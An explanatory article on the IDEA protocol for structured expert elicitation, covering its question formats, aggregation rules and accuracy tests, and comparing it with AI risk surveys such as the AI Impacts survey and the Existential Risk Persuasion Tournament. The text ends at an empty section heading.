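# The IDEA protocol for structured expert elicitation and its use for AI risk estimates

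## Why expert estimates need a procedure, and how AI risk estimates are usually made

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a procedure for getting numerical estimates from a group of experts when data are missing. The experts give private estimates, discuss the group's answers with a facilitator's help, and then privately estimate again. The organisers combine the second-round estimates mathematically.

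People rely on expert judgement when they must make a decision before measurements are available. Ecologists use it to project koala populations across Australia, and people in other fields use it for nuclear risks and volcanic eruptions. An official deciding whether to let in a cargo of fruit needs to know how likely it is to carry a pest, and without data, someone has to estimate that chance. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining such estimates as numbers. Colleagues can put a probability into a model, compare it with someone else's and check it later, whereas two readers of the word "unlikely" may have very different chances in mind.

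*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes the main predictable mistakes experts make when they give estimates without a procedure. One is anchoring, where experts shift their estimates towards a number they have seen, even an irrelevant one in the background material. Experts are also overconfident, so their ranges are too narrow. Sometimes they disagree only because they have interpreted a vague question differently. In a meeting, the group can drift towards the views of its most confident or senior members, while people with contrary evidence keep quiet.

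It is hard to identify a single best expert to rely on. *Who to Trust?*, a short introduction to the protocol by Hemming and Burgman, reports that years of experience, peer recommendation and self-rating do not correlate with performance on relevant, uncertain questions. The combined answer of a varied group whose members judge independently usually beats the group's median member, and sometimes its best one. This is a reason to ask several people and to have them answer separately at first.

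Judging whether a procedure improves expert estimates requires a measure of how good the estimates are. A credible interval is a range that an expert believes contains the true value with a stated probability. Calibration is the match between an expert's stated confidence and how often the expert is right. If a specialist gives ranges for ten quantities and is 70% sure of each, the specialist is well calibrated if seven of the ranges contain the true value and overconfident if only four do. Calibration cannot be judged from a single range, because a 70% interval should miss three times in ten. Experts can also be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful, so calibration is not enough by itself. Measuring it also requires questions whose answers eventually become known, which are easy to find for next year's fish catch but impossible to find for human extinction.

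IDEA grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity, which means keeping out pests and diseases. Mark Burgman, Victoria Hemming, Anca Hanea, Marissa McBride, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues, many of them at the University of Melbourne, developed it. Over about a decade, researchers tested its parts separately in public health, ecology and conservation. They tested the full protocol in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. The 2018 guide set out every step for people running their own elicitations, including those who could only afford to do it by email.

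Most parts of the IDEA protocol resemble parts of older methods. The Delphi method is a family of procedures in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds, traditionally to approach consensus. IDEA keeps the rounds and adds a discussion, but does not aim for consensus. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who did better on test questions whose answers the organisers know, which IDEA allows but does not require. In the Sheffield framework, experts also judge privately before talking, but they finish by agreeing on one probability distribution, whereas IDEA combines their individual estimates arithmetically.

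### One-shot surveys of AI researchers

The best-known numbers on AI risk come from a simpler method, the one-shot survey, in which each expert answers a questionnaire once, without feedback or discussion. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run such surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, the latest with a full published write-up. The group wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives the response rate as 15%.

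In aggregate, the respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the plainest version of the extinction question, respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

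AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different question wordings, and the wording had a large effect on their estimates. Some respondents estimated when machines could do all *tasks*, and others when machines could do all *occupations*. The two events sound nearly the same, but the 50% date for occupations was 2116, about seventy years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that the questions about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The form of the answer also mattered. The 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away when respondents were given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they were given a year and asked for the probability.

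The extinction question came in three versions, with medians of 5% or 10%. The higher median came from the version about humans losing control of AI systems. That is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and extinction in one particular way cannot be more likely than extinction in any way. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. A facilitator who brought the two groups together could have asked them about the difference. But discussion doesn't fix every wording effect, because people who were all asked the same version have no other version to compare it with.

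Another concern is who answers the surveys and what the questions assume. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an existential-risk perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will one day exist. AI Impacts replies to critics that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the median, but it does not answer Dietterich's objection to the questions. Self-selection can matter a great deal elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential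 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience almost the same extinction question, the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%.

Some researchers would rather not ask for probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that forecasting questions hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion in a field. In mid-2024 they collected 4,260 usable responses to a survey that asked, among other things, for each respondent's biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk; malicious use came first, at about 11%. (They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts every survey started. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which is roughly the rate for usable responses.) The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can give extinction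 a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Findings like these show what researchers think, but a risk analyst cannot put them into a model.

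### Exercises with more structure

Unlike a questionnaire, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran in 2022, had most of the parts of IDEA. Its participants were specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. They first estimated alone, then argued in teams over several months, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers reported median estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100 of about 3% among the experts and about 0.4% among the superforecasters, and the gap narrowed little as they argued. Individual answers ranged far more widely. Excluding the few participants who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

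The tournament departed from IDEA mainly by rewarding persuasion and by asking for a single probability of extinction, without a lowest and highest plausible value. Critics also object that the organisers showed participants a list of earlier estimates. This invites anchoring, which is why Hemming and colleagues advise withholding background material until after the first round.

Karger and colleagues also found the largest wording effect in this literature. They gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that this result has been found only once, and that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1% in an ordinary survey, hardly 5%. That is a fair defence of the 5% median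 as a report of what people believe, but it doesn't show which form of the question produces the better estimate, and no outcome is available to settle that.

The Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and Tetlock's organisation, runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It collects forecasts and reasons from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters, and repeats some questions later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Some questions concern risks under a stated condition. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for instance, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would slide into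 authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

LEAP has also asked about events that can be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, this was one of the few milestones that respondents gave less than even odds of being reached within ten years. The answer to one such question cannot show whether a group is well calibrated, just as one missed interval cannot, which is a reason to ask many of them alongside the unanswerable ones.

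Question wording can also lead to errors, even with a good panel. LEAP's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each as the best match for what had happened. They then published the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as its probability. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that these are different quantities. Someone could be certain that 23% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario without believing that it has a 23% chance of happening. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A facilitator hopes to catch this kind of mistake before the second round by asking the experts what they took the question to mean.

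The exercise closest to IDEA in form is a Delphi study of 272 experts that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran in late 2025. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had the experts rate 24 risks in three anonymous rounds. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's ratings and reasons and change their own. They also spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so their answers show some of the uncertainty that a single number leaves out. The experts exchanged views in writing instead of in a facilitated discussion, and the researchers looked for consensus, which is not a goal of IDEA.

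The panel judged that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carry on as they are. For dangerous AI capabilities, the mean estimate was 21.5%, falling to 12% if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These figures are much higher than those from earlier forecasting tournaments, whose estimates for 2030 lay between 0.01% and 0.35%. Much of the difference may come from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, while the tournament threshold they compare this with was 800 million deaths. They present their figures as a summary of expert beliefs and do not claim that they are calibrated. They also concede that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest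 to quantify, and that each may have imagined a different package of "pragmatic" measures, an ambiguity that three rounds of written reasons had not removed.

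## The procedure, from recruiting experts to a combined estimate

The organisers of an IDEA elicitation can remove ambiguity of this kind when they write the questions and again when the experts discuss their first answers. Writing the questions is part of the preparation stage, for which Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months in the 2018 guide. They then allow two to six weeks for a single group to answer at most 20 to 30 questions.

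### Preparation

The team has four roles. The problem owner needs the estimates and decides which quantities to ask about. The coordinator manages the timetable, ethics approval and contact with the experts. The facilitator leads the discussion, and the analyst cleans, graphs and combines the answers. One person can take several roles if this creates no conflict of interest. Everyone on the team needs to know about anchoring, overconfidence and other common biases, because a leading question or remark from any of them can affect the experts' answers.

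Reputation and experience do not predict who will estimate well, so the main requirement for joining the panel is understanding the questions. The organisers also look for people who differ in age, gender, cultural background, education and specialism, in the hope that they will think differently. Groups gain little from having more than 6 to 12 participants, but Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 20 because some will drop out. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the procedure on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and 18 of the 76 participants dropped out between the two rounds.

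Volunteers may also hold stronger views than those who decline. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for doctors who run rare-disease trials, advises organisers to record why people decline. If the pool of experts is large enough, organisers can also pick the panel at random.

A good question leaves the expert in no doubt about what to estimate. Experts in the reef study were asked to estimate the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that the Australian Institute of Marine Science would detect at Rib Reef in 2016 per two-minute manta tow, a survey method in which a boat pulls an observer over the reef. This wording specifies the place, year, unit and counting method, whereas "How common are crown-of-thorns starfish at Rib Reef?" specifies only the place. The guide recommends having at least two specialists, ideally from outside the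 panel, review the draft questions. The agencies that collect the reef data checked the study's 14 questions, but two still turned out to be ambiguous.

Questions should also suit how the experts think about their subject. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking a doctor how many of 20 typical patients would have a given outcome, which is closer to clinical experience than an abstract measure such as an odds ratio.

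### The two question formats

IDEA has one question format for quantities and another for the probability of a single event.

| Step | Four-step question (a quantity) | Three-step question (a single event) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest plausible value | Lowest plausible probability |
| 2 | Highest plausible value | Highest plausible probability |
| 3 | Best guess | Best guess of the probability |
| 4 | Confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the bounds | No fourth step |

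Experts give their bounds first because people who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it. Starting with the extremes makes them look for reasons why the value might be very low or very high. The word "plausible" discourages them from giving bounds that are certain to contain the true value but are too wide to be useful, such as 0% and 100%. *IDEAcology* (Courtney Jones, Geange and colleagues, 2023) describes a free web platform for running the protocol that enforces this order and rejects a best guess outside the bounds.

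In the fourth step, experts choose their own confidence level instead of giving a range for a set level, such as 90%, because earlier tests found less overconfidence when experts chose the level themselves. The level normally has to be at least 50%, since a lower one would mean the expert thinks the true value is more likely to be outside the range than inside it, which few experts intend.

The three-step question has no confidence level because a probability already expresses how unsure the expert is. Asking how sure the expert is of that probability would mean asking for a probability of a probability, which people find hard to give. The answer would also be hard to check, since the event either happens or does not, and nobody can observe its "true" probability. The extinction question in the AI Impacts survey concerns a single event, so an IDEA elicitation would use the three-step question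 for it. An expert might answer 1%, 20% and 5%. The first two numbers show how far the estimate could reasonably move, but the expert does not give a confidence level for that range.

Neither format fully captures what an expert believes. The guide does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value, though Jiang and colleagues treat it as what the expert expects to happen on average. And when an expert is 60% sure that the true value lies within a range, the answer does not show how the other 40% is divided between values below and above it.

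### Round 1 and a common confidence level

The elicitation begins with an inception meeting, usually by teleconference. The team explains why the problem owner needs numbers, acknowledges that many experts distrust the exercise, and goes through the questions. Until the discussion phase, the experts may consult any source and any person except one another. This keeps one expert's mistake from spreading to the others before they have written down their answers. A practice question gets them used to the format. Jiang and colleagues suggest asking them to predict the temperature at noon the next day.

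In a remote elicitation, the experts then have about two weeks to send their private estimates, and the organisers should allow another week or two for late replies. The organisers share background data only once the discussion begins, so that the experts start with their own reasoning and sources.

Some later users have changed this step. Jiang and colleagues send out a dossier of relevant studies beforehand, to save time in the live session. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also has experts read background material before making their first estimates. A dossier makes experts less likely to overlook an important study. But a prominent number in it can bias all the first estimates in the same direction, and the experts are then less likely to notice the error because they have no disagreement to explain.

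When the answers arrive, the analyst looks for slips, such as a lowest value in the box for the best guess or a figure in tonnes where the question asked for kilograms, and checks them with the expert. The next problem is that four-step ranges are not directly comparable. One expert may be 60% sure of a range and another 95% sure. The analyst therefore converts every range to the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%:

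Lower = B − (B − L) × (S/C)

Upper = B + (U − B) × (S/C)

B is the expert's best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest value and C the expert's stated confidence. S is the common confidence level the analyst has chosen.

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 20, a highest of 50 and a best guess of 30, with 60% confidence, and the common level is 80%. S/C is 80/60, or about 1.33, so each bound moves a third further from the best guess, which stays at 30. The lower distance grows from 10 to 13.3 and the upper one from 20 to 26.7, giving a range of about 16.7 to 56.7. If the expert had been 100% sure of the original range, the same formulas would have narrowed it to between 22 and 46.

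Stretching an interval can produce impossible values. If an expert's best estimate is 10 animals and their lowest is 2, with 50% confidence in the interval, stretching it to 80% gives a lower bound of −2.8. The analyst replaces this with zero.

The rule is a convenience that in effect assumes the expert's probability is spread evenly on each side of the best guess, without fitting a distribution to the expert's beliefs. If those beliefs followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), going from 60% to 80% confidence would widen the range by about 52%, not 33%. The converted range can therefore be too narrow even when the expert's own range was sound.

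Hemming and colleagues reply that this stage is mainly for experts to compare their answers, and that in their experience fitted distributions make little difference to the graphs or the discussion. Experts can also widen their ranges in Round 2 if the converted ranges misrepresent their views. This is a good defence of using the rule to draw graphs, but a weaker one for the final estimates, because the analyst applies the same formulas to the Round 2 ranges.

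### Discussion and Round 2

Each expert then receives a graph for every question. It shows the group average and, next to each person's codename, their best guess as a dot and their range as a line. The codenames make it harder for experts to give extra weight to a senior member's answer. The experts also see one another's comments and sources.

The facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value that high or that low. Some answers differ because experts read the question differently, and the facilitator then clarifies the wording. Others differ because only one expert knew about a piece of evidence. The group does not have to agree at the end. If experts still disagree after sharing their evidence, the problem owner can see from the spread of their answers how uncertain the matter is, and pressure to reach consensus would hide that uncertainty.

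In the reef study, experts held the discussion by email over ten days, and the facilitator collected and circulated their comments each day. Email is cheap and lets people in different countries take part, but experts tend to be less engaged, and some exchanges never reach a conclusion. Jiang and colleagues now recommend live video workshops, which they used for two clinical trials. They found that 15 minutes was generally enough to discuss two quantities, and they offered three sessions so that busy doctors could choose one. Experts hear only from the people in their own session, so each session needs a varied group.

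In Round 2, experts again give their estimates privately. They may keep their first estimates, but the organisers want them to do so deliberately. The platform that Courtney Jones and colleagues built requires experts to re-enter every number and give a reason, even if nothing has changed. It also plots their numbers as they enter them. Jiang and colleagues recommend telling doctors roughly how many patients' worth of evidence their answers imply. If a doctor has treated 30 patients but gives a range that implies evidence from 500, the doctor has good reason to widen it.

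The analyst leaves out anyone who dropped out after Round 1, combines the remaining estimates and sends the results to the group for approval. The final report should document every step and show the individual Round 2 answers next to the combined estimate. Jiang and colleagues add a step that is not in the 2018 guide: registering the plan publicly before the elicitation starts, as the US Food and Drug Administration recommends. If the plan names the combination rule, readers can see that the team did not choose it after looking at the answers.

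### Combining the estimates

The simplest rule is quantile aggregation, which averages the experts' lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. If one expert's 80% range is 16.7 to 56.7 with a best guess of 30, and another's is 40 to 60 with a best guess of 50, the group's range is about 28.3 to 58.3 and its best guess is 40.

In linear pooling, the analyst fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers and averages the distributions. The difference from quantile aggregation matters most when experts disagree. Suppose one expert gives an 80% range of 10 to 20 and another gives 80 to 90. Quantile aggregation produces a range of 45 to 55, which is as narrow as either expert's own range and covers values that both consider unlikely. Linear pooling produces a distribution with two peaks and an 80% range from the low teens to the high eighties. This keeps the disagreement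 visible, but the range may be too wide to help with a decision. In *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, Hemming calls the choice between informative ranges and well-calibrated ones a value judgement.

Both rules can treat the experts equally, but performance weighting, an optional element taken from Cooke's classical model, gives some experts more influence than others. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* (Hanea, Hilton and colleagues, 2022) explains how this works. The experts answer test questions along with the real ones, and the analyst weights each person by combining two scores, one for calibration and one for how informative their answers are. If there are no test questions, all experts get equal weight.

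In the guide, Hemming and colleagues recommend quantile aggregation with equal weights. It is quick, the experts can follow it, and it requires no assumption about the shape of their beliefs. The recommendation is provisional because studies have reached different conclusions about which aggregation rule is most accurate. Courtney Jones and colleagues, who include Hemming and Hanea, write that IDEA prescribes no particular rule, although their platform calculates only this one.

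The best choice also depends on what the estimate is for. The trials that Jiang and colleagues advise on need a full probability distribution to combine with patient data, and three averaged numbers do not provide one. Their primer therefore includes code for linear pooling as an alternative. Teams that pool must decide for themselves how to fit distributions, because the protocol offers no guidance on this, as Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*. Performance weighting is harder for rare diseases, because few quantities are known well enough to use as test questions.

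### The starfish example

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the procedure with six experts' answers to the question about starfish at Rib Reef. In Round 1, five of the six gave a best guess of 0.50 starfish per tow or less. The group mean was 10.16, so the sixth expert, codenamed LouLou, must have guessed about 60. After the discussion, LouLou and two others revised their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14.

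The guide does not explain LouLou's answer, but the reef study gives a likely reason. One participant, who may well be LouLou, admitted during the discussion to having written 60 by mistake, apparently confusing the question with one about the percentage of the reef that coral covers, and changed the answer to 0.6. An analyst could have deleted the 60 and reached a similar average, but would not have known without asking whether the expert had made a mistake or had seen signs of an outbreak. The guide therefore advises discussing outliers and removing only those that are clearly wrong, such as a probability above 100%.

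The improvement looks so large partly because the group estimate is a mean. Five of the six Round 1 answers were 0.50 or below, so the median was too, and using it would have removed most of the error before the discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the median of the first-round estimates to limit the effect of outliers.

The remaining error could still have mattered. The Australian Institute of Marine Science treats 0.22 starfish per tow as the start of an outbreak. The group's final estimate was above that threshold and the true value was below it, so a reef manager relying on the estimate would have prepared for an outbreak that the survey did not find.

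The example shows how discussion can correct a misreading, but not whether it improves accuracy on average. Discussion can help more than usual when someone has made a huge mistake. On another question, a persuasive member might talk the others out of a correct answer. The reef study also had no comparison group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, so some experts might have corrected themselves just by rereading the question. To find out how often discussion helps or harms accuracy, researchers need many questions whose answers the experts cannot yet look up.

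## What tests of accuracy have found

The reef study included 14 such questions, about coral bleaching, water temperature, river discharge and other things that agencies would measure over the following months. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided the 76 participants into eight groups for the discussion, and five to nine people in each group stayed for Round 2. The researchers could score only 13 of the questions because the method of recording stranded turtles changed partway through.

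To compare errors across questions with different units, they rescaled each question so that the lowest best guess anyone gave became 0 and the highest became 1. They then measured the gap between each guess and the true value on a logarithmic scale and averaged the gaps across questions. A score of 0 is perfect, and the worst possible score is about 0.3.

| | Error in Round 1 | Error in Round 2 |
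|---|---|---|
| Median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Median group (members' estimates averaged) | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| All 58 people who finished, averaged together | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Averaging and discussion both reduced error. Averaging alone cut the typical error from 0.042 to 0.032, and the second round, after discussion, cut it further to 0.027. If the second round is counted first, it cut the typical individual's error from 0.042 to 0.035, and averaging then cut it to 0.027. Averaging therefore accounts for between half and two-thirds of the total gain, depending on the order. A typical group's average before discussion was slightly more accurate than a typical individual's estimate after it. Averaging the estimates of all 58 people was no more accurate than averaging those of one small group, which supports the advice to keep panels small.

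Calibration improved less clearly. In Round 1, the 80% ranges of both the median individual and the median group contained the true value on nine of 13 questions (69%). In Round 2, the median group reached 77%, which is close to the ideal 80% but amounts to only one more question. Four groups gained a question, one lost a question and three did not change. The ranges did not get wider on average, so the improvement did not come from vaguer estimates.

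Participants were reluctant to change their best guesses and typically revised only three of the 13. About two-thirds of these revisions moved closer to the truth. The group averages moved closer only 52% of the time, but they still improved overall because moves toward the truth tended to be larger than moves away from it, as when someone corrected a misreading like the 60 starfish.

Some of the second-round gain may not have come from the protocol. For example, news of coral bleaching on the reef spread between the two rounds, and participants raised their bleaching estimates. The researchers had no comparison group, so they could not separate such effects from those of the protocol.

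### The intelligence forecasting tournament

The IARPA tournament produced far more data. Five university teams spent four years forecasting political, economic and military events. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. The Melbourne researchers ran IDEA groups as part of a team led by George Mason University.

IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and one who gives 70% to an event that does not happen scores 0.49. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. (The tournament's version also counted the error on the event *not* happening. This doubles every score but leaves percentage comparisons unchanged.)

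*The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012) compared the first year's results with the unweighted average of a pool of analysts' forecasts. Three IDEA groups in the United States beat this baseline by 10%, and four in Australia beat it by 51%. The team's prediction market, in which people trade on the outcomes of events, beat it by 47%.

The Australian groups' apparent narrow win over the market is uncertain because they answered different questions, which the researchers had matched to the official ones in timing, structure and context. A Brier score depends partly on how predictable the events are, so Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, warn against comparing scores from different sets of events. The American groups answered the tournament's own questions, so their 10% is the more reliable figure.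 Wintle and colleagues suggest that the Australian groups did better because their members were more diverse, but the difference in questions could explain the gap just as well. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, later reported that the protocol did well against both an equally weighted pool and a prediction market.

In the first year, participants who revised their forecasts scored 23% better in the second round than in the first. This figure excludes those who kept their first answer, so the gain across all participants must have been smaller.

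Over the four years, 150 people answered at least one question in both rounds, and together they covered 155 questions. Only 19% of the events happened. A forecaster who knew only that rate and gave every event a 19% chance would have scored about 0.15. The combined IDEA forecasts scored between 0.09 and 0.10, depending on the combination rule, so the groups knew something about which events were more likely.

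The researchers also used the tournament to study whether accurate forecasters stay accurate. From the third year, they put the previous year's most accurate participants into "Super-groups", without telling them that their group was special. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue that past performance can be a useful guide to future performance. Critics of this view argue that stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure. The IDEA data are rather limited for settling this, since only eight participants returned every year and none answered more than 96 questions. The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, tested a similar idea with many more people.

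### Predicting which findings replicate

In the repliCATS project, the Melbourne researchers used IDEA to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. A finding replicates if a repeat of the study produces a statistically significant effect in the same direction. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a test with 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. Over two days in 2019, five groups of five judged the same 25 findings, with about 15 minutes of private study and 15 minutes of discussion for each.

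Other scientists had already carried out the replications, so participants could have known some of the results. The researchers excluded ten findings that had attracted media attention and asked anyone who was confident of an outcome to stay out of the discussion.

The average of all 25 participants' final estimates was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%). About half of the findings had replicated, so giving the same answer every time would have been right about half the time. Hanea and colleagues report that the average participant was right on 75% of the findings, so averaging the estimates added about nine percentage points.

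In the earlier projects that these findings came from, prediction markets were right on 71% to 86% of findings and simple surveys on 58% to 86%. IDEA's result, 21 correct out of 25 (84%), is near the top of both ranges, but the comparison is loose. Wintle and colleagues used only findings that had undergone a large, statistically powerful replication, and they acknowledge that this may have helped their participants. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, which covers nearly all the market results and most of the survey results.

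The evidence on discussion is somewhat firmer, because each person made 25 estimates both before and after it. Of the 625 best estimates, 254 moved closer to the outcome after discussion, 121 moved further away and 250 did not change. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate. The average Brier score fell by 0.03, a modest improvement given that individual first-round scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25. People who rated their own expertise low improved most, as one would expect if they were learning from better-informed colleagues.

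Success in psychology may not carry over to other fields. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts, without using IDEA, forecast the results of five replications in preclinical cancer research. The experts expected success in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the five replications succeeded. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but not an error that most of the panel shares. Discussion might correct a shared error if someone in the group spots it.

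### Question format, status and discussion

Researchers have also studied parts of the protocol separately. Hemming and colleagues cite a test by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) as support for letting experts choose their own confidence level in the four-step question. This format reduces overconfidence but does not remove it. Participants in the reef study used it, and their 80% ranges still missed the true value about three times in ten in Round 1.

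There is less evidence for the three-step question, the one that matters for single events. Its designers hope that thinking about the lowest and highest plausible probability leads to a better best estimate. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend always asking for bounds, but call this reasoning a "sensible but insufficiently tested intuition".

The advice not to choose experts by status rests partly on a study by Burgman and colleagues (2011), and the reef study supports it. In the reef study, neither experience nor self-rating predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants had not been recommended by their peers. The only clear difference was between men and women. Women's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and men's 61%, partly because women gave wider ranges. Yet participants named 85 men and 37 women as people they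 considered experts.

Knowledge may still matter. Most people in these studies knew a good deal about the subject or a related one, so the results are weak evidence of how a random member of the public would do. In the repliCATS test, participants who scored higher on a quiz about statistical concepts were more accurate, especially after discussion. An organiser may learn more from a short test of relevant skills than from a CV.

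Discussion can also do harm, because if people copy one another, their errors become more alike and no longer cancel. A 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, cited by Wintle and colleagues, suggested that even slight social influence can undermine the wisdom of a crowd. This does not seem to have happened in the tournament. Hanea and colleagues report that the dependence between participants' answers was effectively the same after discussion as before. One reason may be that participants did not have to reach agreement.

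It remains unclear how much discussion contributes to accuracy. Participants in the reef and repliCATS studies saw the other members' estimates before discussing them, and comparing one's answer with the group average can improve it even without discussion. To separate the two effects, researchers would need some groups that see the estimates but don't discuss them.

### The dispute over combination rules

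Researchers disagree about whether to combine experts' estimates of quantities by averaging their ranges or their probability distributions. Lichtendahl and colleagues favour averaging quantiles, such as the ends of the ranges. But disagreement between experts does not widen the averaged range, so the group can inherit its members' overconfidence. This happened to some extent in the reef study, where averaging the ranges of all 58 people gave 80% ranges that contained the truth 69% of the time in both rounds, the same as the median individual in Round 1. Averaging made the best guesses more accurate but did not make the ranges better calibrated.

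The other disagreement is about whether to weight experts equally or by their performance on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 73 studies that used Cooke's classical model and, as Hemming and colleagues report, found that performance weights can improve group judgements further. Colson and Cooke used cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the test questions and checking the result on the others. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compared the two approaches using 322 experts from 63 professional studies. According to the review by Hanea and colleagues, performance weights usually gave better calibrated and more informative results than equal weights.

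This strongly supports performance weighting where good test questions exist. But cross-validation shows only that experts who did well on some test questions also did well on others. The organisers still have to assume that the test questions are similar enough to the questions they care about.

All of this evidence also concerns quantities. When experts estimate the probability of an event, a single yes-or-no outcome shows little about whether the forecast was good, so organisers need far more test questions. Hanea and Hemming write in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol* that calibration requires "hundreds of similar questions". The guide limits a whole elicitation to 20 to 30 questions, so performance weighting is impractical for most panels that estimate event probabilities.

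Hanea and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that need no test questions. They compared 21 combination rules on the repliCATS data, and as many of them as the data allowed on two sets of tournament forecasts, one from the IDEA groups and one from the Good Judgment Project. Some rules gave more weight to people who offered narrower ranges, changed their minds more after discussion or gave more reasons. The rules differed little in accuracy. On the repliCATS data, Brier scores ran from 0.11 for the best rules to 0.15 for the worst, and on the tournament data the best and worst differed by 0.02 or less. The simple average and the median were often among the weakest, but not by enough to justify a strong ranking.

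The aggregation method that has most consistently performed best takes the simple average and pushes it away from 50%. With the setting used for the repliCATS data, an average of 70% becomes about 94%. This works when the average is usually on the right side of 50%, because the group is then right more often than its average implies. However, the researchers chose the settings that worked best on outcomes they already knew, which gave this method an advantage it would not have in practice. The same setting would also be unsafe for rare events, where it turns an average of 5% into about one in a million.

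### Independence, rival protocols and rare events

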